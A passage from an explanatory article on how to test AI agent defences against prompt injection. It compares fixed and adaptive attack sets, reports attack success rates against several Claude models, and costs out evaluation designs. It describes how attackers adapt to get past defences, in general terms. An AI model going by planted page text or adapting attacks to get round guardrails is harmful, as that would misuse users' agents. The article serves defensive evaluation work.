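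The comparison has two limits as evidence about adaptive attackers. Anthropic describes the test as adaptive but doesn't state whether the attackers could revise their attacks against auto mode specifically. If they tuned them only against unprotected models, the fixed-set bias applies. Also, Claude Cowork always runs with the probes on, so no user can run the baseline configuration. A third arm with probes alone would show what an actual user gains by switching to auto mode.

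The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is thus stronger than the evidence. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) more carefully claims that preventing injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the Gray Swan test.

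### What fixed attack sets remain good for

Adaptive testing takes a lot of machine time. In the 100-task study described earlier, ten search attempts per task in each attacked arm would add as many as 2,000 runs per agent, or 233 machine-hours, to a design that otherwise needs 140 machine-hours. The result also depends on the attacker's skill, so another laboratory may struggle to repeat it, whereas a fixed set of attacks gives every laboratory the same test.

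Fixed sets of attacks are good for finding failures. A defence that can't stop known attacks doesn't need an adaptive test, so running a fixed set first would have saved the benchmark's testers several searches. Fixed sets can also show whether an update has reopened an old weakness, or which part of a defence stops the attacks. Text planted on a page can reach every agent that opens it, so many real attackers may never adapt to a particular defence.

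A good score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't predict resistance to other attacks. On the Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 and in nine against Sonnet 5. The two tests differed in their tasks as well as their attacks, so adaptation may not fully explain the reversal. Fixed sets also become less useful over time. Anthropic retired its previous one after several successive Claude models scored at or near the maximum.

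A reasonable compromise is to run the fixed set on every task and an adaptive search on 30 of them. With ten search attempts and three fresh scoring runs per task in each arm, that adds at most 780 runs, or 91 machine-hours.

### When there is no attacker

Evaluators can test defences against deliberate misuse adaptively, because a user whose request is refused can rephrase it. This kind of testing doesn't apply to accidents, such as an agent overwriting an old PDF because the new one has the same name, since nobody is trying to get past the guardrail.

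A guardrail can still be fitted too closely to the test. It might catch duplicate names in the Documents folder but miss them on a network drive. The equivalent precaution is to vary the state of the task, for example by moving the old file, changing its format or placing it outside the visible part of the window. Testers should create these variants after the developer has frozen the guardrail, and run the same ones with and without it.

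Attacks and accidents should also be scored differently. An attacker will look for the worst case, so attacks should be scored by the most successful one within the budget. Accidents happen as often as the circumstances that cause them, so their main figure should be the average over variants, weighted by how common each is in ordinary use. Searching for the most damaging accident variant would show testers where the guardrail is weak, but not how often a user will lose a file.
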